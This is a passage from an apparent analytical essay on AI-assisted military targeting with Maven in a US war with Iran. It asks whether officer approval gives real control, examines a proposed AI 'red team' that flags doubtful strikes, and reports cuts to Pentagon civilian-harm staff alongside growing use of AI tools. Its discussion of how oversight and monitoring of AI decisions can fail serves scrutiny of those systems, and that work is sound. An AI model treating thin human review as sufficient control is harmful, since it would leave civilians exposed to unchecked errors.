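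The argument for speed is strongest for targets that move or are about to fire. If a missile crew needs half an hour to launch and leave, finding it in ten minutes may save the people the missile would have hit. The argument is weaker for a fixed compound that had been in the database for more than a decade. The opening attack may have needed many simultaneous strikes to achieve surprise, but that is a reason to finish checking beforehand, and the commanders could also have begun with targets whose records were up to date.

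### Whether approval amounts to control

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case supports this concern. An officer can judge a recommendation only with the information on the screen, and in Minab the official record described a military site. By contrast, the West Point cadets who resisted wrong advice could see a picture of the aircraft.

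An approval step can still work if the reviewer has the evidence, the time to read it and the authority to refuse. The Israeli officer who noticed that a list of suspected fighters was really a list of exam candidates stopped a serious error because he looked at the evidence behind the list.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that armies cannot keep reviewing targets as they do now at this tempo and should redesign the process. It divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure would be correct only if one person reviewed every target in turn, but the concern about tempo still applies with more reviewers. The article proposes using AI as a "live red team", a second system that searches for reasons not to carry out each strike. These could include legal problems or political ones, such as the effect on ceasefire talks.

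The benefit would come from directing reviewers' attention. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and the second system flags half of those along with 5 per cent of the sound ones. Reviewers who spend an hour on each of the 59 flagged targets can look properly at ten real errors. If they divided the same 59 hours among all 1,000 targets, they would have about three and a half minutes for each.

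Ten wrong targets would still go unflagged, and busy officers might treat them as safe, as some staff apparently did with Maven. A second system that read the same outdated database as the first would probably flag none of the resulting errors. The author acknowledges other dangers, including a "triage trap" in which software determines which options a commander sees, and the time needed to question a machine's reasoning. The author treats these as problems the design must address and insists that investigators must be able to trace how a system reached its recommendation. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed.

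### No rejection rate, and fewer people to count the harm

No official body is known to have published how often officers rejected or altered Maven's recommendations in the Iran war. The Pentagon acknowledged that American operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Calculating an error rate for the software from such a total would require knowing which strikes Maven had recommended.

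Civilian deaths alone are not enough to establish what went wrong in a strike. On 1 September 2026 an explosion at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak killed five civilians. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), cites a Washington Post report that American aircraft had aimed six weapons at a nearby communications complex and that one missed. If so, the target may have been correct, and an officer who rejected it as a software error would have been mistaken. An officer who knew about the wedding could still have had good reason to delay the strike.

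Working out such causes takes investigators and records, and the Pentagon has cut both. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), dated 13 May, covers a 2022 plan for preventing and responding to civilian casualties. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the Pentagon had made progress on the plan until 2025, when officials effectively began shutting parts of it down. According to Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون*, by the end of that year they had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives, and 133 actions were unfinished.

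The Pentagon stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm, and this is the most important finding for measuring overrides. On the day the evaluation came out, the commander of the Iran campaign said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) notes that the database could have helped corroborate them. Without such checks, a mistaken strike may stay in the records as a success.

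Critics disagree about whether the inspector general's evaluation went far enough. Just Security reads the evaluation as showing that the Pentagon is violating its own policy and federal law. Wes Bryant, who formerly led harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, called the evaluation a "whitewash" that played down how thoroughly officials had dismantled civilian protection work.

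Software has taken over some of the civilian-protection work. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that the centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and that service members now use Maven and another AI system, AskSage, to assess where civilians are. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian-protection work. These tools might let a small team cover more sites. But if Maven helps both to select a target and to judge whether civilians are nearby, one outdated record can make both results wrong in the same way, and an officer would not detect the error by comparing them.
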